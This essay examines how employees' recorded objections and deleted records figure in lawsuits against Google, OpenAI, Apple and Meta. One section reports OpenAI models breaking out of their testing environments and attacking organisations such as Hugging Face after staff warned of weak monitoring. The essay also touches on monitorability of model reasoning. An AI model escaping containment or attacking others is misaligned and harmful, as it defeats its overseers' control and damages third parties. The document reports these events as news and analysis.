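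In her April 2025 ruling, Brinkema wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on evidence and its misuse of legal privilege "may well be sanctionable", but she declined to act "at this juncture", according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025). Like Mehta, she added that her decision did not condone Google's failure to preserve chats.

An adverse inference is mostly useful for filling gaps in the evidence. Both judges found enough in the surviving documents to rule against Google, so they had little need to assume anything about the missing documents, though Google did win on one of the government's advertising claims. The penalty therefore depends on how much other evidence survived and whether there is a jury to instruct, which makes it a weak deterrent for a company deciding how to set up its chat system.

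In January 2025 the states in the Texas case asked the court to instruct the jury that it must presume the chats were unfavourable. In May 2025 plaintiffs in a New York advertising suit also sought permission to request an adverse inference, according to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*.

### Privilege and its limits

A company can also keep a document but withhold it. In the search case, the Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022) accused Google of instructing employees to misuse attorney-client privilege to hide ordinary business documents. At the Epic trial, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, admitted that he had sometimes marked emails privileged just to show that they were confidential. Emily Garber, a Google lawyer, testified that staff copied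 lawyers on emails because they believed this made the emails more likely to count as privileged. She called this "fake privilege", and Donato let Epic raise the practice before the jury.

The law protects much less than those employees thought. Marking a business email privileged or copying in a lawyer does not by itself make it privileged. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can protect what ordinary employees tell their company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a company lawyer that a brake fails in the cold, the other side can't demand that message, but it can question the engineer under oath about the brake.

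A fake privilege claim can still work because the other side doesn't see the document. The other side usually gets a log with dates, names and a short description, and has to guess which entries to challenge. In the advertising case, Google withdrew or reduced its privilege claims on more than 40,000 documents, which the Justice Department said had caused "administrative chaos". Judges also rejected many of Apple's privilege claims in its dispute with Epic.

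Valid attorney-client privilege may be the bigger problem for the person objecting. The privilege belongs to the company, and its current management decides whether to waive it. An employee who takes a concern to the legal department, as many codes of conduct advise, may be unable to retrieve the record of it later, with some exceptions in whistleblower cases.

Privilege does not apply when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit or conceal a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer did not know. The party seeking the documents must offer some evidence that this exception applies, and the judge can then read the documents in private before deciding.

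Parties rarely succeed in invoking this crime-fraud exception, but in October 2025 a judge applied it to communications about research on teenagers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to young users. Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court found that company lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about such harm to reduce Meta's liability, and she ruled that Meta could not withhold the communications. Meta called them routine legal advice and said that nobody had deleted any findings. If Williams is right, the lawyers were influencing what the researchers recorded, much as General Motors' training influenced the words its engineers used.

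OpenAI lost a privilege claim for a different reason. Authors suing it for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books. OpenAI first said it deleted them because it had stopped using them, and later claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some with its lawyers. The reason was that a party can't offer an innocent explanation and then withhold the documents that could show whether it was true. OpenAI said it would appeal, and the district judge can review this kind of order.

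### Messages designed to disappear

Apps such as Signal let users set messages to delete themselves. These messages are harder for a company to manage than Google's chats, because the timer is on an employee's phone and the company may never have had a copy. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division announced new wording for their preservation letters and document demands that explicitly covers collaboration tools and disappearing messages. They warned that failing to keep such messages could lead to obstruction charges. The agencies presented the wording as clarifying existing duties, so those duties would remain if a later administration dropped it.

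People who object also have reasons to like disappearing messages. One Google employee wrote that colleagues kept history off "so that we can speak (more) freely", and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent directors his criticisms of the chief executive in a disappearing email. People may ask fewer questions when an organization keeps everything, as happened at the Federal Reserve. But if their messages disappear, objectors can't later prove that they said anything.

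### Records that nobody decided to make

Meeting software can now transcribe a call, label the speakers and circulate a summary within minutes. Such records would have shown GM's investigators who attended the ignition switch meetings and who raised doubts, without anyone having to take notes. The software also records things a cautious employee would have decided not to write down.

Rule 37(e) covers the loss of information and doesn't require anyone to create it. A company that never transcribes a meeting has lost nothing under the rule, but one that deletes a transcript after foreseeing a lawsuit may have committed spoliation. Lawyers therefore have an incentive to recommend leaving transcription off for sensitive meetings, where dissent is most likely to matter. As a compromise, a company can keep only the automated summary, but the software can leave out doubts or attribute a remark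 to the wrong person. Transcription also raises the issue of consent. A class action filed in California in August 2025 accuses Otter.ai, which makes a transcription assistant, of recording people who had not agreed to it.

In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence of copying. The requirement ended for new conversations that September. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

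Chatbot conversations can also be used as evidence against the person who wrote them. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could use documents that Bradley Heppner, a finance executive charged with fraud, had made with Anthropic's Claude. Heppner had used the chatbot to work through a possible defence, then sent the results to his lawyers. Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer, that its terms gave Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and that his lawyers had not told him to use it. The law is not settled, however. The same month a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT material as preparation for her lawsuit. An engineer who drafts an objection with a chatbot may leave a record of every earlier draft, including blunter ones, and the employer may have them all if the engineer used a work account.

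## Three cases in which objections at OpenAI became public

Several objections raised inside OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, have become public. Lawyers obtained Sutskever's memo through discovery, even though he had sent it as a disappearing email. A newspaper reported that staff had debated whether to call the police about a user, and lawsuits followed. Reporters also read emails in which employees had warned about the testing of new AI models. How an objection becomes public affects how far outsiders can rely on the account. Sutskever had to answer questions under oath about what he had written, whereas newspaper readers often get only a paraphrase and an unnamed source.

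### Sutskever's memo and the Musk lawsuit

In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board. He wrote a 52-page memo about Sam Altman, the chief executive, and sent it to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. In November the board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days.

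The memo became public because of a lawsuit in which Altman's honesty with his executives was at most a side issue. Elon Musk helped to start OpenAI in 2015 and left its board three years later. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had broken a commitment to run it as a non-profit. A magistrate judge ruled that Altman's dismissal was relevant to the case, and on 1 October 2025 Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, showed Sutskever the memo and questioned him about it.

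Sutskever testified that the directors had asked for the document. He had already told them what he thought, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots he used came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever confirmed that he thought Altman should go. The memo was therefore more a case for dismissal, written at the request of people who could act on it, than a spontaneous protest.

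Sutskever kept the memo about Altman from him because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. When Molo asked what would happen if it did, Sutskever described only "a generalized concern". The precaution failed because copies survived. Sutskever had also written a similar memo about Brockman, and he testified that his lawyers had a copy. His lawyer told him not to disclose anything he had learned from them about who else had one. If nobody had saved the memo about Altman, its disappearance would probably have been lawful, because Musk had not yet sued.

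Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then asked Sutskever what he had checked. He had written in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati had also told him that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. Eddy asked why he had not checked that with Brockman, and he replied that it hadn't occurred to him. The memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, on a safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

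Sutskever told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but had not learned any facts that changed his mind. He also said the process that led to Altman's removal was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Sutskever's testimony shows that some of the memo's claims were third-hand by the time the directors read them, though it doesn't show that any were false. There was some sign of this in the memo, which traced the Y Combinator claim to Murati's conversation with Lightcap and presented the Stripe claim as Sutskever's understanding. But it took questioning under oath to establish that he had not checked with Lightcap or Brockman. The memo is good evidence that a board member distrusted the chief executive and told other directors so before they acted, but it is poor evidence of what happened at Y Combinator or Stripe.

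Murati had also written her own critical memo in 2022, so the later fight over Altman's dismissal cannot have influenced it. This matters because Sutskever relied on her so heavily.

Brockman's journal is a more awkward kind of record because he wrote it for himself. In late 2017 he worried in it that telling Musk they were committed to the non-profit would turn out to be a lie if they set up a company a few months later. OpenAI accused Musk of taking the entries out of context. A private journal can show doubts that its author never raised with colleagues or anyone else, so it is not a record of dissent in the usual sense, but lawyers can still obtain it. Single entries are also easy to misread, because people use journals to try out thoughts that they later reject.

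The trial ended without a ruling on any of this. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims as untimely. Old records can hurt the person who sues as well as the company, because they may show how early that person knew enough to complain.

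Musk said he would appeal, and OpenAI dismissed his case as sour grapes from a competitor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, diary entries and text messages, and reports that Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses who testified that they had concerns about Altman's truthfulness. The public learned a great deal about how OpenAI's leaders saw one another, but no court decided whether they had broken a promise to Musk, and nobody asked the jury whether Altman had lied to his staff.

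### The debate over a user in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. Human reviewers looked at the conversations, and OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

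The Wall Street Journal first reported the internal debate. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the conversations. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the account had not met the company's threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

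OpenAI repeated this position to the Canadian government on 26 February. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see when it banned the account (O’Leary, 2026). She also disclosed that OpenAI had found Van Rootselaar's second account only after the name became public.

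That threshold depended heavily on the word "imminent". The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who doubted in June that one was about to happen may have been right. The employees who wanted to call the police seem to have been asking a different question, whether this person was dangerous. There are reasons for a strict rule, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom write violent fiction or vent, and a needless police visit can do harm. Without knowing how many other accounts looked as alarming that summer but led to no violence, an outsider can't tell whether the objectors had better judgement than their colleagues or just a lower threshold that proved right this time.

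OpenAI has since moved towards the objectors' view. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, the means and the timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess hard cases. She wrote that, under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

She said that the company had worked on the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI relaxed the threshold before the shooting, it had a chance to look again at accounts it had recently closed, including this one. In March, Solomon told Altman that he wanted that kind of review for every message the company had flagged in the past year, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.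 Knowing when the threshold changed would also help show whether the argument among staff had anything to do with it.

Altman apologised in April in a letter that a local newspaper published. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

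### Who decided not to call the police

Families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports their claim that the GPT-4o model was a defective product, built to reinforce a user's violent thoughts instead of challenging them. The rest of their case depends on internal dissent, because the families allege that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account.

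Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own suits on 2 September. They added a more specific allegation, that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision with Altman's approval, but it does so "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet prove.

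Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no part. The published accounts differ on who wanted to make the call and who decided against it:

| Account | Who wanted to alert the police | Who decided against it |
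|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on the Journal's report | Some of about a dozen employees | Management |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, on the same report | Not specified | The dozen employees who had debated it |
| O’Leary, for OpenAI | Not mentioned | OpenAI, after human review |
| April complaints, in NPR | A safety team | The company's leadership |
| September complaints, in Bond | The Intelligence and Investigations team | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
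| Kwon, in Bond | Not addressed | Not Lehane |

Even two accounts of the same newspaper report disagree about how the decision was made. The company looks much worse if managers rejected a recommendation from the people whose job was to assess threats than if the employees talked over a hard case and settled on a ban, with some of them unhappy about it. In the statement that Bond quotes, Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but he does not deny that some reviewers had recommended a referral.

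Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR he was not surprised that the company had failed to contact the authorities, and accused it of "incompetence and greed". He was describing habits he saw at the company, and he may know no more than other outsiders about this decision. He thinks the law should require companies to report threats.

### Where the Tumbler Ridge suits stand

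Eby blamed the September suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). He said the province intended to join the litigation, and it later did. That month, OpenAI began asking the court to dismiss the suits, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). It argued at first that the cases belonged in British Columbia. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little compensation.

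By November there were 41 suits, and on the 18th OpenAI and Altman moved to dismiss them all. Their two main arguments were that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot much as it protects books and video games, and that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn the police about a user (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

The second argument determines how much the employees' objections matter in court. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers answer that neither the company nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist. If the court agrees and finds no other duty, this part of the case would fail even with proof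 that reviewers wanted to call the police, because OpenAI would have had no legal obligation to follow their advice.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, and he questioned whether lawsuits like these are the right way to regulate speech.

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep sealed. The documents are due out on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

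The conversations will let the public judge how alarming the account looked, although readers, unlike the reviewers, will know what happened afterward. The order does not cover the employees' messages to one another in June 2025, which would do more to establish who recommended what. The plaintiffs will probably get those messages through discovery if the suits survive the motion to dismiss.

### Emails before the attack on Hugging Face

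In the summer of 2026 OpenAI investigated an incident in which its models had broken out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models and data. In late September The New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives in writing months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models while the company tested their capabilities. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the Times report.

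The Times had seen the messages, so readers can be fairly confident that the warnings and replies exist. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the workers, who spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the matter. Employees and independent security researchers also told the Times that the exchanges were part of a pattern of OpenAI not putting security first.

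The replies are at least as informative as the warnings. Miller's email to Uber's executives shows that he warned them of a danger, but not what they thought of it. At OpenAI, the executives gave the schedule as their reason. They may have had other reasons that they did not put in an email, such as a belief that the existing safeguards were good enough, but a reader who knows about the attack will be inclined to assume they had none.

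Reporters also found these emails by looking back after the attack. OpenAI's staff have probably sent many warnings about problems that never occurred, and nobody leaks those. This warning matches what followed more closely than the one in Miller's case, since the employees complained about the monitoring of models under test and models escaped during testing. Even so, the emails can't show that better monitoring would have stopped the attack.

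Other employees had been complaining about security for much longer. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 4 November 2026) draws on Reuters interviews with five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

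Staff were worried about theft, whereas the two emails were about models getting out. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anybody with access could see the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. Staff also worried about research documents on the code-hosting site GitHub and the chat service Slack.

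Reuters published the story after federal agents had charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. The five people's earlier complaints described a different weakness. They more closely match an allegation in a court filing that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up executives' plans to visit Saudi Arabia.

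OpenAI disputes parts of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain its model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". Two of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had begun to change course. One of them said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. If that is right, the company has accepted at least some of its staff's criticism, though it made the move years after the first complaints.

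Regulators are now also looking at the escapes. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents, how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigator who obtained the emails could also read the messages sent before and after them, which the Times's readers cannot see.

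### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, days after the Times report, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did so because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust. No public account identifies any of them as a source for the Times report or as an author of the emails.

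The Wall Street Journal reported that the three fired researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before they were fired. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI was punishing critics, since many of its staff were speaking publicly about AI risk. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development.

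Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied the following week with a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. They complain that conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They do not allege that OpenAI dismissed them for objecting to anything.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The letter defends him by saying that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

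Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, which is people's ability to check what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out. The three say that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents.

According to the letter, Wang's case involves no outside organisation. An executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked for it to be removed, but the IT department failed to do so. She accidentally opened a sensitive message because both inboxes appeared together. She says she told the executive within minutes.

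The three also deny being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni were trying to get companies to agree on limits for such designs, and the three argue in the letter that the leak undermined that work. They mention a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo, and say that OpenAI never raised it with them. They also deny telling the press about their dismissal.

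The dispute is narrower than the exchange suggests. The researchers agree that Korbak and Balesni communicated closely with outsiders and that Wang opened an email not meant for her, but they disagree with OpenAI about whether this broke any rule. OpenAI refers to "established" procedures, while the three say the company was still making them up during the investigation. OpenAI's public statement also treats three different cases as one, without saying which information each person mishandled or who received it. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold these details, such as protecting the information or its former employees' privacy, but outsiders cannot check the charge without them.

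The letter is also imperfect evidence, because the three wrote it after losing their jobs and have an interest in describing the old rules as vague.

OpenAI has a written policy on raising concerns, but the researchers also asked for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. On 12 September Altman had publicly committed to giving independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

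The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI was right about all three, because colleagues who don't know what the researchers did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations are safe, and may cautiously have fewer of them. If the company was wrong, some of the proof should be in its own systems. Balesni's exchanges with his managers, Wang's message to the executive and her requests to the IT department would all carry dates from before the dismissals. The three researchers probably lost access to those messages when they lost their jobs, and may need to sue to obtain them.

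## What a recorded objection proves against a company

Lawyers mostly use an objection to prove what somebody at the company knew or intended. Engineers can establish whether an airbag works, but how much the carmaker pays, or whether anyone goes to prison, can depend on whether the company knew it might fail. Executives rarely write down that they know they are doing something dangerous, so an email from a worried employee is often the best evidence available.

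### What plaintiffs and prosecutors have to prove

The law distinguishes several states of mind, and the more serious ones usually take more than a warning to prove.

| State of mind | What the record of an objection can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Who received a warning, and when | Whether the recipient believed it |
| Knowledge | A reply in which the recipient accepts the facts | Whether the recipient saw any legal duty to act |
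| Wilfulness | That the recipient saw the duty and went ahead anyway | How much harm followed |
| Conscious disregard | That someone senior understood the risk to other people and accepted it | Whether that risk caused this plaintiff's injury |

Miller's email to Uber's executives would easily have proved notice. The OpenAI executives' reply about the release schedule is also some evidence of knowledge.

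Conscious disregard can lead to punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. One ground for them in California is clear and convincing evidence of a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford to Richard Grimshaw, who was badly burned as a boy in a Ford Pinto fire. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld that figure in 1981, partly because crash tests had shown Ford's managers how vulnerable the fuel tank was.

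Prosecutors use objections in much the same way. In 2013 Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director of the blood-testing company Theranos, told its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, by email that its tests were not ready for the public. Prosecutors relied on his warnings at her fraud trial in 2021. The jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts about patients, the people Rosendorff had worried about.

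### Why the employer usually can't keep the message out

Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its contents are true. However, the Federal Rules of Evidence let one side use the other side's own statements against it. For a company, those include an employee's statements, such as emails, about matters within the scope of the job, if the employee made them while still working there.

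A written objection can be used against the company even if the employee had no first-hand knowledge of its subject. Second-hand claims like those in Sutskever's memo can therefore reach a jury more easily in a document than through a witness, although a judge may still exclude the parts that repeat what outsiders said. The company can also argue that the subject was outside the employee's job. If Miller did manage Uber's trucks, Uber might have made this argument against his complaints about its cars.

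Even that argument fails if the plaintiff only wants to prove notice. An email saying that a car is dangerous shows that its recipients had a warning, whether or not the car was dangerous, so it isn't hearsay when offered for that purpose. The distinction matters more in California's state courts, where the rule for using an employee's statement against the company is narrower than the federal one. The employee generally needs authority to speak for the company on the subject, which a senior executive may have and a junior engineer probably doesn't. A judge can then admit the engineer's email as proof of a warning and tell jurors not to treat it as proof of the danger, though jurors probably don't keep the two apart.

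### Whose knowledge counts

Because a company can know things only through people, the law usually treats it as knowing whatever its employees learn about matters within their duties, whether or not they tell anyone else. An objection can therefore put a company on notice even if it went no further than a line manager.

Some courts go further and add up what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. The bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the court reasoned that a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing up its work. The same reasoning could have been used against GM if some staff knew that cars were stalling while others knew that a stalled car had no airbags.

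Other courts refuse to combine employees' knowledge when the accusation is fraud or wilful wrongdoing, because a company can't intend something that no individual in it intended. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to do so in 2010, in a case about false claims for government money.

In California, a company can owe punitive damages only if an officer, director or "managing agent" committed, authorised or ratified the wrongdoing. The state's supreme court limits "managing agent" to people whose decisions ultimately determine company policy. A warning that went no higher than a team lead may therefore prove negligence without supporting punitive damages. This is probably one reason the Tumbler Ridge complaints try to place the decision about the police with OpenAI's senior executives.

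### Phil Schiller's objection at Apple

Epic Games, which won the case involving Google's missing chats, also sued Apple. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk's case against OpenAI, rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law. Apple took a 30% commission on payments made through its own system, and she ordered it to let developers use buttons and links that sent customers to pay elsewhere.

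*Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), a later federal appeals court ruling, describes how Apple responded. In May 2023 the company compared two proposals. Under the first, Apple would charge nothing on purchases through outside links but restrict how the links looked and where they appeared. Under the second, it would lift most of those restrictions and charge a 27% commission. Apple combined the second proposal's commission with the first proposal's restrictions.

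Apple had calculated that its 27% commission would make using a link more expensive for developers than staying with Apple. The 27% was its usual commission less 3% for payment processing, but processing a payment elsewhere cost developers more than 3%. Staff also calculated how many customers would abandon a clumsier purchase, and at what point developers would lose more from linking out than they saved. By the hearing in May 2024, Apple had no evidence that any large developer was willing to accept its terms.

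Phil Schiller, the executive in charge of the App Store, had argued for complying with the order and against charging the commission, partly because Apple would have to police developers to collect it. Luca Maestri, then chief financial officer, wanted the commission, and Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with Maestri's team. "Cook chose poorly," Gonzalez Rogers wrote in her order of 30 April 2025, which held Apple in contempt of court.

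Schiller's objection showed that Apple had chosen its response deliberately, since a senior executive had urged the decision-makers to take the lawful alternative. The judge noted that Schiller had sat through the original trial and read her whole judgment, while Maestri and Alex Roman, a vice president of finance, had done neither. She did not accept their ignorance as a defence for Apple, because what Schiller knew counted as Apple's knowledge.

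The internal documents were even more damaging to Roman. He testified in 2024 that Apple had not settled on its fee until 16 January that year, the day it announced the plan. The documents showed it had chosen the main terms in July 2023. Apple also said it had relied on a report by the consulting firm Analysis Group, but the report was dated January 2024. Gonzalez Rogers called this reliance a sham, wrote that Roman "outright lied under oath", and referred him and Apple to federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt. She did not refer Cook, who had made the decision.

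### The privilege claims and the appeal

Much of this evidence came out late. After six days of hearings in May 2024, Gonzalez Rogers suspected that Apple had constructed its stated reasons for use in the lawsuit, and ordered it to hand over every document about the decision. Apple claimed privilege over many of them, but lost or withdrew most of those claims.

On appeal Apple defended only two documents in any detail, both internal presentations about how to respond to the injunction. It argued that the court's order had prompted them and that each began with a slide about the order's terms. The appeals court applied a test of whether a document's main purpose was legal advice. Both presentations failed because the later slides analysed revenue, and a business discussion does not become legal advice just because a court order prompted it. Apple had already been able to black out the passages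 that did contain legal advice.

A company that disobeys an order can normally be held in contempt even if it sincerely believed it was complying, as long as that belief was unreasonable. But Apple had argued that Epic needed to disprove Apple's good faith, so the appeals court held that Apple couldn't complain when the judge examined its motives. A company that claims good faith gives the other side a reason to look for employees who disagreed. In upholding the finding of bad faith, the judges cited the revenue calculations and the date of the consultants' report, and did not mention Schiller. His objection made the bad faith easier to explain, but the finding would probably have survived without it.

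The appeals court upheld the contempt finding on 11 December 2025 but reversed part of the remedy. Gonzalez Rogers had barred Apple from charging any commission on outside purchases. The appeals court said that Apple had broken the order by charging a prohibitive commission, but that this did not make every commission unlawful, and it sent that part of the remedy back to her. It also found some of her restrictions too broad. Strong evidence about Apple's motives could justify a contempt finding, but it did not determine what the court could order next.

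Apple then went to the Supreme Court. The appeals court had agreed on 6 April 2026 to delay its ruling's effect but reversed that decision on 28 April, according to the papers Apple (2026) filed with its request for a stay. On 30 June the justices agreed to hear the case (Esfandiari 2026, *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling*), but limited their review to one legal question (iClarified 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*). Apple argues in its brief that a court shouldn't punish it for violating the "spirit" of an injunction (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). In late November, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft were urging the justices to uphold the ruling (Levytam 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

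If Apple wins on that point, its executives' motives will matter less, because the judge will look mainly at the wording of the injunction. Apple might still lose part of the case, since the appeals court found that two of Apple's restrictions violated the injunction's literal terms.

### Meta and its young users

Schiller's objection concerned an order that Apple clearly had to obey. The trials over Meta's treatment of young people involved vaguer warnings and harm much harder to trace to a decision.

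On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms for children and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta and Google's YouTube the next day. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned Meta the larger share of both.

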